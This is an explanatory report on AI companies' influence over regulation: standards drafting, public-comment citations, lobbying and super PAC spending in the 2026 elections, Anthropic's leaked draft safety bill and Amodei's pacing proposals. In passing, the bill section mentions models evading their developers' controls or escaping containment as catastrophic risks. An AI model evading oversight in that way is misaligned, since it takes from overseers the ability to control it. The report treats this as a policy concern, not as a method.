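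Technical standards get much less public attention. The EU AI Act states many requirements in general terms and leaves the details to standards. Two private European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, were given the job of drafting these through a joint committee called JTC 21. If a company follows a standard that the EU has formally accepted, regulators presume that it meets the corresponding legal requirement, so the committee's choices can determine how demanding the law is in practice. These standards mainly concern AI used in sensitive areas such as hiring. For general-purpose models, the EU's code of practice serves a similar purpose.

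Drafting a standard takes years of meetings, and large companies can afford to send engineers to them, while most charities can't. A European researcher told Wei and colleagues that industry's over-representation on standards bodies could lead to capture, and an employee of an EU think tank suggested that some companies might be delaying the work on purpose. Only one interviewee made the second claim, and standards for a new technology can also run late because engineers disagree about how to test it. If companies were kept out, committees would lack engineers who build AI systems and might write tests that nobody can perform.

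### What companies put in writing

American agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments from anyone and consider them before making the rule final. This leaves a public record of what each side told the regulator. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) used this record in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* to test for information capture, in which well-funded companies send agencies so much technical material that other people can't keep up and officials come to rely on it.

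Researchers gathered comments on 40 proposals and requests for information about AI from ten federal agencies. After removing very short submissions and copies from mass campaigns, they had 2,664 comments. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited. The model found 81 to 90 percent of the citations in a set they had marked by hand. They then compared types of commenter, adjusting for comment length.

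Businesses cited less evidence in their comments than every other group except individuals. Comments of equal length from government bodies, universities, civil society groups and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as those from businesses. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which relied mostly on websites. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture.

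Trade associations, which usually speak for companies, cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual businesses and government documents at more than twice the rate. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies make informal comments while their associations supply the legal argument. A comparison that looks only at businesses therefore understates how much evidence industry provides.

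The researchers also found no reliable difference between types of commenter in how often they cited their own work, though they had expected businesses to do so unusually often, as companies had in debates over public health. Of the 779 commenters they examined, 38 produced 55 percent of all self-citations, and more of those 38 were civil society groups than businesses. When businesses cited their own research, 64 percent of it was preprints (papers that have not been peer reviewed), compared with 38.5 percent for universities. Tran and colleagues treat the difference in preprint use as a lead for further study.

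They also argue that industry's sparse citations conflict with its calls for "evidence-based policymaking", which they think may be a way to delay regulation. But their business category covers companies of every kind, so the companies that cite little may not be the ones making those calls. Citation counts are also an imperfect measure of how much information a comment provides, because a frontier developer's most useful knowledge, such as the results of its internal tests, is often unpublished. A comment that reported those results would contain no citation but could still be more informative to the agency than one with many citations.

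Researchers also disagree about how much comments change rules. Tran and colleagues cite work by the political scientist Susan Webb Yackee and others, who found that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, have disproportionate influence on final rules. They also cite Love's study of 854 federal rules, which found that in about two-thirds of the cases where an agency referred to a comment, it made no related change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments partly to protect rules from legal challenge.

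### Why regulators still need the companies

Officials who lack technical knowledge also make bad decisions. Grantmakers at a technology foundation gave Wei and colleagues the example of Facebook, which for years let advertisers target housing ads by race. The grantmakers said technology companies had sometimes broken existing rules for as long as ten years because enforcement officials "didn't understand what was happening".

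Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former regulators at the US Environmental Protection Agency, who said they valued comments from companies and others that contained data and technical recommendations. Companies have some reason to help regulators, since a badly designed rule can be expensive to follow without improving safety.

The compute threshold in the EU AI Act shows why this help is hard to use. To set one sensibly, legislators need to know how much computation developers use and what models trained with that much can do. Developers know this best, but they also benefit from a higher threshold. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees described industry attempts to raise the act's thresholds so that fewer models would count as advanced. But if legislators had refused to consult developers, they might still have set the threshold in the wrong place.

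It matters whether officials can check what companies tell them. Someone could verify a company's report of how much computation its model used. The company's view that a threshold should be higher mixes facts with a judgement about how much risk is acceptable, and its engineers have no special authority on that judgement. Officials who lack the time or skill to separate the facts from the judgement need outsiders to do it for them.

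### Watchdogs that need the companies' goodwill

AI safety groups are among the obvious candidates for capture by AI companies. These nonprofits study the dangers of advanced AI, advise governments and criticise developers. In November 2026 one of their leaders claimed that Anthropic had nearly captured them.

On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, launched *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a campaign against the company. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build AI that can improve itself while using a reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, and conclude that it "is not a safe AI company". According to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026), the center also accused Anthropic of dropping promises to pause development unilaterally and of lobbying to weaken safety bills.

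Dan Hendrycks, the center's executive director, then said that numerous AI safety groups had privately agreed with the statement but felt unable to sign it without risking relationships or future funding. He wrote that Anthropic had "almost, but not entirely, captured the ecosystem meant to hold it accountable". *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reproduces his message, which names none of the groups and gives no example of Anthropic withholding money from a critic. Hendrycks's organisation had also run the campaign, so it had an interest in explaining why some groups had not signed.

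The statement's signatories include leaders of safety groups such as the Future of Life Institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, ControlAI and PauseAI. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who co-founded an organisation that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies, told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". Open criticism on this scale rules out complete capture, which Hendrycks didn't allege, but it is weak evidence about the groups that stayed silent. Some may have feared for their funding, while others may have thought the statement unfair or preferred to press the company in private.

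Anthropic's spokesperson told Nolan that the company had tried to create a "race to the top" in which developers compete on safety, and that it remained true to that vision. This general defence addresses the complaint about Anthropic's conduct but not the one about its critics' independence. A group that hopes for a grant from Anthropic, or from people who grew rich on its shares, has a reason to soften its criticism even if nobody at the company asks it to. The statement's supporters could strengthen their case by naming the groups and tracing their income.

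A month earlier, the blogger Scott Alexander had answered a broader accusation, that companies promote fears about AI to win rules that shut out competitors. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Alexander adds that the heads of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote. This is good evidence that the companies did not invent the fear, but it doesn't answer Hendrycks, who complains that people who sincerely hold it are keeping quiet about one company.

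## Lobbying and election spending by AI companies

AI companies also pay for influence directly. They hire lobbyists to make their case to officials. In 2026 the companies, their executives and their investors spent far more on trying to sway congressional elections.

### What the companies spend on lobbyists

American law does not limit how much a company may spend on lobbying. Once the spending passes a small threshold, the company or the firm it hires must file a report every quarter. The report lists the amount spent, the lobbyists' names, the bills and subjects they worked on, and the chambers of Congress and federal agencies they contacted. It does not have to name the officials they met or show whether the company supported or opposed a bill. Executives who spend less than a fifth of their time on lobbying generally don't have to register as lobbyists.

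OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip company Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), a review of lobbying filings by the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group. That was 23 percent more than in the previous quarter and 61 percent more than a year earlier. The three companies have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in the first nine months of 2026.

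Older technology companies spend more. Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* that Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any large technology company. *Big Tech is spending $226,000 a day on lobbying Congress* (Munis, 2026) takes its figure from an advocacy group's estimate for the industry's largest companies early in the year. By comparison, the $7.5 million from OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia is about $82,000 a day. However, Meta lobbies on many subjects besides AI, and the filings don't divide the money by subject.

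All these sums are tiny beside the industry's income. *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), a study by Campaign Legal Center, which wants tighter limits on political money, says that by some measures the American AI market had passed $100 billion in revenue for the year by September. The three companies' lobbying in 2026 comes to about two cents for every $100 of that, though the comparison is rough because many other companies share the market and Nvidia also sells abroad. Lobbying this cheap can pay for itself even if it rarely works. A company facing a rule that would cost it $200 million a year could spend $5 million fighting it and come out ahead on average with a one-in-twenty chance of success.

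### How company money reaches an election

Companies may not give their own money to candidates for Congress, but since the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision in 2010 they have been able to spend unlimited amounts on elections independently of the candidates. Three kinds of organisation handle most of this money.

| Organisation | What it can do | What the public can learn |
|---|---|---|
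| Company PAC | Collect voluntary gifts from employees, up to $5,000 a year each, and give limited sums to candidates | Larger donors, and which candidates got money |
| Super PAC | Raise and spend unlimited sums for or against candidates without coordinating with them | Larger donors, and whom the committee paid |
| Nonprofit of the type known as a 501(c)(4) | Campaign on issues, do some election work and give to super PACs | Usually not the donors |

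Anthropic set up an ordinary company PAC, AnthroPAC, in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026), but most of the AI money went through super PACs and nonprofits. When a nonprofit gives to a super PAC, the public filing lists the nonprofit but not its donors, so critics call this "dark money".

A super PAC can also obscure where its money goes. Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC network, paid more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future, OpenAI-Linked Super PAC Network, Held Back* (2026), which summarises an investigation by the news site The Intercept. The Campaign Legal Center complained to the Federal Election Commission in May that these payments broke the rule requiring committees to name the consultants and advertisers they pay.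 Leading the Future has said its tactics are legal. In late October the commission still had too few members to act on the complaint.

### Two networks with opposite aims

Leading the Future started in August 2025 with promises of more than $100 million. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, together gave another $25 million. The network wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its supporters argue that fifty different sets of rules would slow American developers and help China (Stan, 2026, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*).

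Leading the Future's network announced more money than its committees reported receiving. The network said by April that it had raised over $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Filings by its three committees showed $75.8 million by July, according to Citation Needed's *Networks*, a tracker run by the independent researcher Molly White. Some of the rest may have gone to the network's nonprofit, Build American AI, and some was promised but never given. Leading the Future had said that the Brockmans would give $50 million in all, but in June Brockman told OpenAI staff that he had no plans to give more. He wrote that the super PAC had become a distraction for them. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that employees had criticised his gift as an attempt by OpenAI's leadership to block regulation. A group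 of them pledged more than $200,000 to a rival super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance.

Public First began a few months after Leading the Future, to counter it. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, run its party committees. Its main known backer is Anthropic, which gave the associated nonprofit, Public First Action, $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. By the end of June, the nonprofit said it had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). The nonprofit does not publish a list of donors.

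In its February announcement, Anthropic (2026) listed the policies it hoped the money would promote: transparency rules for frontier developers, export controls on AI chips, targeted rules on biological weapons and cyberattacks, and no preemption of state laws unless Congress passes stronger safeguards. Anthropic (2026) added in its July announcement that neither gift may be used to influence any candidate's election. This restriction matters less than it appears to, because if Public First Action would have paid for public education anyway, Anthropic's money frees other donors' money for elections.

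The two networks disagree most about whether federal law should preempt state AI laws, but neither takes an absolute position. Carson said in CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026) that preemption would be natural if Congress passed a comprehensive law. Josh Vlasto, who helps lead Leading the Future, denied that his group opposed all state laws. Both groups support some rules to protect children online.

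Meta set up its own political committees, focused largely on state politics. An anonymous tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, lists Forge the Future for races in Texas and Making Our Tomorrow for Illinois. It describes two others as dormant: a California committee and a national one, American Tech Excellence, which had $45 million. The two active committees had spent only $1.6 million by early March, according to an earlier version of the tracker, *AI PAC Independent Expenditures* (2026).

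### The campaign for and against Alex Bores

The Leading the Future network made Alex Bores its first target in November 2025. Bores, a New York state assemblyman who helped write the RAISE Act, was seeking the Democratic nomination for a safe seat in Manhattan. *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025) reported that he was far from the front of a crowded field and that the attack brought him attention. By February 2026, the network had spent $1.1 million against him, and Public First's Democratic arm had spent $450,000 in response, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026).

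Leading the Future supported the RAISE Act after New York's governor got legislators to weaken its reporting duties and penalties, but it kept spending against Bores, who helped write the law. CNBC reports that the group attacked him largely because he had pushed for a stricter version.

In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculates from federal records that the two networks had spent $21.3 million for and against Bores by the June primary. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, also counts other pro-safety groups and reports $19 million for Bores and $8 million against him. In both counts, most of the money supported him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, another Democrat, who won 39 percent of the vote.

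The result was not clearly a victory for the money spent against Bores. Lasher had been the favourite, with $10 million of support from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York, and he had also campaigned on AI safety. On election night he told the AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you." By October he was calling for "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026) in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*. Before the vote, Piper (2026) argued in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* that the attack had helped Bores. It may have helped make him known early on, but nobody knows how he would have done if both networks had stayed out of the race.

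### The November results

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, by White's count. In an analysis published five days before the vote, Sledge found that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races, which could decide control of Congress. Late spending may have raised that share somewhat. The two main networks, Leading the Future and Public First, put $50.7 million into primaries. By October 26, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election and Public First had spent $1.1 million.

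One explanation is that the networks recognised how unpopular AI had become. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a campaign finance watchdog, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated public anger about data centres and job losses. In a poll of likely voters in three states, about three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate backed by an AI super PAC, though the Guardrails Alliance commissioned the poll.

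Leading the Future spent heavily on only one competitive general election race. Two linked super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, who lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". The pro-regulation side had mixed results. Public First's network spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Republican congressman from Colorado, who lost his seat. It also spent $960,000 helping a Republican in Alabama win his primary, but a Democrat beat him in November.

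Democrats won control of Congress in the same election (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*). A national swing toward Democrats could have decided the Colorado and South Carolina races even without AI money.

Some of the most widely quoted figures also combine cryptocurrency and AI spending. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that candidates backed by the two industries' super PACs had lost nine of the twelve competitive races decided by then, with $74.7 million spent on the losing side. But cryptocurrency groups spent $64 million of that on a single Senate race in Ohio, so the total is a poor measure of AI money.

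### Did the money buy seats?

By the end of June, 25 of the 28 candidates whom Leading the Future backed had won their primaries, one had lost and two had not yet faced voters. Public First Action's candidates had won everywhere except in the Bores race. A group can produce a record like these by backing people who would have won anyway. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC on which Leading the Future modelled itself, advertised a success rate of about 92 percent in 2026. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 that were competitive.

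Political scientists have tried to avoid this problem with experiments. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine new ones. In these experiments, campaigns contact randomly chosen voters and leave others alone, so any difference between the two groups comes from the contact. Their best estimate of contact's average effect on vote choice in general elections was zero. Most voters already know which party they prefer. Persuasion works better in primaries, where the candidates share a party and voters may know little about them.

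This gives a super PAC a good reason to concentrate on primaries, as the AI networks did. Most of the experiments tested visits, calls and mail, so they are weaker evidence about millions of dollars of television advertising. But they fit the South Carolina result better than does the idea that a rich industry can win a Senate seat just by spending enough.

### Did it deter other legislators?

A campaign against one legislator can be worthwhile even if it changes no votes, as long as it scares other politicians. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that super PACs are partly "sending a signal to other politicians". Leading the Future warned that it would target anyone who led a push for AI regulation without the industry's input, while Public First promised to support anyone who did so.

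Hopes for this strategy come from the cryptocurrency industry's experience. Fairshake, the industry's super PAC, spent heavily in the 2024 elections, and Congress then passed a major law the industry favoured on stablecoins, a type of digital currency. The spending may have helped, but the new president also favoured the industry, so the law might have passed without it.

The public evidence so far suggests that AI election spending has not deterred politicians from supporting regulation. Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat running for the Senate in Michigan, called in October for a ban on superintelligent AI, and won his race. Leading the Future spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a congressman who co-sponsored a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act, which is unlikely to have discouraged his colleagues from backing regulation. Leading the Future received no new donations in the third quarter.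 In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

But deterrence would be hard to detect, because these sources would not record a legislator who decided against introducing a bill after seeing the attacks on Bores. Researchers could look for the effect in the next Congress by checking whether legislators who had sponsored AI bills before the spending began became more cautious, compared with similar legislators who had not.

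### Did it buy access?

Spending on safe seats does little to change who wins, but it may earn a future legislator's gratitude. Sledge said in a podcast from The Intercept (2026) that AI, cryptocurrency and gambling are unpopular, so their super PACs run advertisements on other subjects and expect the winners to remember who helped them. By July, Leading the Future had spent $9.3 million supporting Republicans and $7.2 million supporting Democrats, which would give it allies in office whichever party won.

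*Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) reports an experiment that supports part of this account. A political organisation asked 191 congressional offices for meetings with local supporters. It told a randomly chosen group of offices that the attendees were donors, and told the others only that they were constituents. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when they expected donors.

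A legislator has at least as much reason to notice $500,000 of friendly advertising from a super PAC as a small donation, even though the advertising is not a gift to the candidate. However, the experiment measured meetings and did not test whether donors changed anyone's vote. Nobody has run a comparable test on AI companies. Lobbying reports don't name the officials contacted, so outsiders can't easily check whether the candidates the networks supported now meet the companies more often.

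### The companies' defence

Anthropic defends its gifts as open participation in a debate that others were already paying to shape. It wrote in February that it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while "vast resources" went to groups opposing regulation. It argued that the rules it favours would subject companies like itself to more scrutiny, and that they should apply only to developers of the most powerful models so that they would not hold back smaller developers. It announced its gifts although the law did not require Public First Action to name it as a donor.

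OpenAI, by contrast, says that no outside political group represents its views, and Brockman said he donated in a personal capacity. The distinction is fair in law, but it persuaded few of the employees who objected, since Brockman is the company's president and Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, helped found the super PAC.

AI money supported both sides, which weakens the charge that the whole industry bought light regulation. But the Campaign Legal Center objects to the size of the sums, whatever their purpose. It counts more than $180 million in election-related donations from AI companies, executives and investors, including Anthropic's. In its view, a few people with a stake in AI regulation are drowning out everyone else, even when those few disagree with one another.

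## When AI companies ask to be regulated

Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to a group that campaigns for AI rules. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also asked for laws that would let the government stop a company like Anthropic from training a new model. A company can want rules that bind it for several reasons, and believing that its own products are dangerous is only one of them.

### Why a company might want a rule

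The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman described one reason a company might ask to be regulated in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). A company can gain from an expense it also has to pay, as long as its competitors' expense is greater. To gain this way, it doesn't have to sell at a loss, as it would in a price war, or drive its rivals out of business.

Suppose a company sells 100 million subscriptions a year, and a new rule adds $2 to its cost per subscription but $6 to its rivals'. If the market price rises by $5 as a result, the company makes $3 more on each subscription, or $300 million a year, minus whatever it loses from customers who leave because of the higher price. If the price rises by only $1, the company makes $1 less on each subscription. The company therefore profits from the rule only if the rule raises the market price by more than it raises the company's own costs.

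Many compliance costs are fixed, meaning they are about the same whatever a company's size. A $10 million bill for tests, lawyers and audits would take 20 percent of the revenue of a company earning $50 million, but only about 0.015 percent of the revenue of one earning $68 billion. In August, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported a similar annual revenue rate for Anthropic, $70 billion, in *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026). A fixed cost doesn't change the expense of serving one more customer, so it helps a large company mainly by driving out small competitors or discouraging new ones from starting.

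A company may also want the law to require its competitors to do what it already does. If it spends $50 million a year on safety tests that a rival skips, a law requiring the tests adds nothing to its costs and makes the rival pay for them too. The public can also gain, because the careful company no longer loses business by being careful.

Sometimes a company wants a weak law to avoid a strict one. If there is an even chance that the states will pass laws costing it $400 million, its expected loss is $200 million. It should then welcome a federal law that costs it $50 million and preempts state laws.

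Finally, the people who run the company may think that the danger is real. Some of the evidence about Amodei predates Anthropic. According to 凤凰网, relaying a report by The Information, his safety team at OpenAI worried before training GPT-3 that the model might match human abilities in general, and this concern delayed a $1 billion investment from Microsoft for months. In a closed meeting in 2026, he rejected a proposal to improve Anthropic's image by promoting AI's promise for drug discovery, on the grounds that AI raised questions of human survival.

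A sincere belief doesn't rule out the other motives. An executive who thinks AI is dangerous and his own company is the most careful may honestly conclude that a rule that hurts his rivals is good for everyone.

### Who still bears the cost when small firms are exempt

Because of the $500 million revenue threshold in the three state laws, the company earning $50 million would avoid most of the $10 million cost. Relative to revenue, the burden is now heaviest just above the threshold, where a developer earning $501 million would pay 2 percent of its revenue, more than 130 times the share paid by the company earning $68 billion. A developer earning $499 million would have a reason to delay growing or to sell itself to a larger company. But probably few companies of that size can afford to train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, so the number affected may be small.

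Developers of open-weight models have a different problem. They publish their models' weights, so anyone can download and run the models. Once people have downloaded a model, the developer can't withdraw it, see what they do with it or stop them from removing its safeguards. A duty to shut down a dangerous model might be impossible for such a developer to meet, however much it spends, while a company that runs its model on its own servers can turn it off. The revenue threshold doesn't help a developer that belongs to a large company, because California counts affiliates' revenue as well.

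Open-weight models compete with Anthropic's closed ones. 凤凰网 reports that the heads of Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta have all criticised Amodei, directly or indirectly, and that one complaint is that he exaggerates the risks of open models. Nvidia and Meta have an interest in the matter, since both have published open-weight models. But if nobody can recall a model's weights, a dangerous open model is harder to contain as well as to regulate. A rule that falls hardest on open-weight developers could therefore be a barrier to competition or a proportionate response to a greater risk. To tell which, a regulator would need evidence of what people can do with models as capable as the ones it covers.

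### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16, 2026, *Politico* published the confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could stop a developer from releasing or running a model only when there was a foreseeable and imminent risk that it would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

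Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and assess developers and their models. Developers could pay them, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. Hashim (2026) points out in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that nobody would license the evaluators or set standards for them, so they could certify themselves. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.

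To stop the model, the department would then have to petition a federal court and make its own detailed case, separate from anything the evaluator had reported. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. No other federal agency or official could suspend a model, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

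The draft would preempt state laws on frontier AI, including those of California, New York and Illinois, but not laws on child safety or civil rights. Hashim adds that it would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill already before the House, would restrict states less.

Safety advocates objected to almost every part of this. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that unlicensed auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, pointed out that the court would have to weigh the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it in use. He concluded that the bill would probably make court orders against dangerous models harder to get than under existing law.

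These weaknesses would make one another worse. Mowshowitz points out that the developer's chosen evaluator would probably be the government's only source of information inside the company. If that evaluator reported little to keep its client, the Commerce Department would have little evidence to present to a judge, who would not have to defer to the department.

The draft also gave the department no power to set standards for evaluators or to define a safe model. With state laws preempted, only a new act of Congress could have made the rules stricter. This is a strange choice for Anthropic, because Amodei had complained that political institutions move far too slowly for AI in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the June 2026 essay linked to the policy framework behind the draft. Hashim did praise the draft's provisions on company security, models that escape containment and the use of AI to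 automate AI research.

### What Anthropic said about the draft

Anthropic first responded by defending the bill. A spokesperson told *Politico* that it represented proposals the company had been advocating since June, and called them "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on."

A few days later Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, accepted some of the criticism in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces. Cimino said that preemption should be narrow and "scalpel-like", and promised to revise the wording so that states could still regulate evaluators' standards and a developer's capacity to shut down a model. He defended the use of courts because the power to halt a model is substantial and open to abuse, but agreed that the bar must not be so high that nobody uses the power. He compared the process to emergency action against workplace and chemical hazards. Mowshowitz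 replied that in workplace cases the government can get a temporary court order without even notifying the employer, which stops the hazard before the case is argued.

Cimino also said that the risk threshold came directly from California law. The figures of 50 people and $1 billion do match SB 53, but that law uses them to define which risks a developer must assess and disclose. Anthropic's draft used them to limit when the government could act. It also required the risk to be imminent, while SB 53 requires it to be material. A model that could help an amateur make a dangerous virus might pose a material risk for months before anyone could show that an attack was imminent.

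Amodei gave his account on December 7, after Bullock wrote that Anthropic should be judged on its actions. Like Cimino, he said that congressional offices had asked for the text, but he added that it was not even a first draft of a bill, according to 凤凰网's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026). He said the team had mistakenly presented the text as a complete bill and made the preemption clause too broad, and he took responsibility for both mistakes. He said he had not read the text because it wasn't a serious attempt to pass a law. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that he said Anthropic's position on regulation had not changed.

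This account fits poorly with the October statement, in which the spokesperson called the text a bill and urged Congress to act on its policies. The federal affairs team may have treated the document as more final than Amodei did. Even so, the text could influence legislators without Amodei having read it, and those who received it could not have known that he hadn't.

The same post described much heavier involvement in state laws. Amodei said that he personally wrote several alternative designs for SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, and called the governor about it. After SB 53 passed, Anthropic promoted stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts. Many readers were angry that the head of an AI company was designing laws for his own industry, and some said his real aim was to suppress open-source competitors. The post shows that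 Anthropic helped shape many bills, but it is weaker evidence of motive. Whether the bills would have hurt open-weight developers depends on what each bill required.

### Fear of arbitrary government power

Anthropic had reasons to want courts to review the government's decisions about it. In February 2026 it refused to drop its bans on the Pentagon using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a designation intended mainly for suppliers that foreign adversaries might exploit. Anthropic challenged the label in court. The Commerce Department also restricted the company's most advanced models during the year, according to 凤凰网.

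Hashim reads the leaked draft as an attempt at self-protection by a company that "a capricious executive branch" had targeted. Even people who want strict rules can reasonably fear such targeting, because an official who can halt a model at will can also threaten to halt it to win a concession on something else, such as a military contract.

Mowshowitz takes this danger seriously but draws a different conclusion. He writes that the government can already block a model in practice, and that it blocked Anthropic's Fable 5 in an ad hoc way that damaged relations with American allies. He would prefer a formal power to stop a model at once, followed by a quick challenge in court. That arrangement would still protect a company from a vindictive official, though the company would bear the harm of a wrongful halt until the court ruled. The fear of abuse is thus a good argument for judicial review,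 but a much weaker one for telling the judge to count only the harm that a halt would cause.

### The call to slow development

In September, a month before the leak, Amodei had published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He asked companies to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and asked democratic governments and industry to govern the speed of AI development together. He also asked the United States to seek cooperation with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably, according to Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026).

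"Pacing" had no agreed meaning. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) distinguishes it from a pause, because it means choosing how fast development should go instead of stopping it. But he adds that the idea is easy to endorse, while any particular way of doing it is much harder to defend. Until someone specifies a mechanism, opponents can attack proposals nobody has made, and supporters can promise more than any real policy would deliver.

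Amodei (2026) made his proposals more specific on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the most capable models. The speed limit would make a developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. For pacing, he had considered limiting the computing power companies use for research into new capabilities. He now preferred to have an agency block models that reach a set level of capability without matching safeguards, according to Parekh (2026), in *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*.

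The essay asked for a good deal more than the draft bill had six weeks earlier.

| Question | Leaked draft, October | Amodei's essay, November |
|---|---|---|
| When could the government stop a model? | Only when there is a foreseeable and imminent risk of a catastrophe | When the model's capabilities exceed its safeguards, even during training |
| Who would decide? | A federal court, if the Commerce Department petitions it | A qualified agency, through a defined process |
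| Who would test models? | Evaluators who certify themselves | Government agencies or evaluators they license |
| What would happen to state laws? | Federal law would preempt most laws on frontier AI | States could go further in most areas |

The essay kept the concern about arbitrary power, since Amodei wanted the defined process to prevent secretive decisions. He also wrote that obeying the new rules should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it caused. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agreed with him about state laws and lawsuits.

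Without waiting for a law, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and adopted a 14-day waiting period before using a new frontier model to improve its successor. Hours later, Altman and Greg Brockman published an essay calling for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, and OpenAI disclosed that it had paused training its most capable models in September. Parekh notes that the essay proposed no role for government or means of enforcement.

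### Could the companies agree among themselves?

If the leading AI companies all wanted to slow down, American antitrust law would make it risky for them to agree to do so. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a deal between competitors to hold back a better product looks much like a cartel's deal to limit output.

A safety motive might not be a defence against an antitrust claim. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of professional engineers that had banned its members from competitive bidding. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court did not accept that competition itself was dangerous. Companies may, however, lobby together for a law. In 1961 the court decided that railroads had not broken the Sherman Act by campaigning jointly for laws against their competitors in trucking, even though the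 railroads meant to hurt those competitors.

Gold's report on lobbying spending in the third quarter of 2026 indicates that AI companies were raising antitrust by then. The argument for an antitrust exemption is that a company which slows down alone may lose its customers to one that doesn't, so each goes faster than it would like. The risk is that executives who meet to agree on the pace of research could also fix prices, or agree on safety standards that only their companies can meet. Congress could reduce this risk by limiting an exemption to named safety measures, requiring officials to attend the meetings and setting an expiry date. The Defense Production Act already gives companies some protection from antitrust suits when they make voluntary agreements under government supervision.

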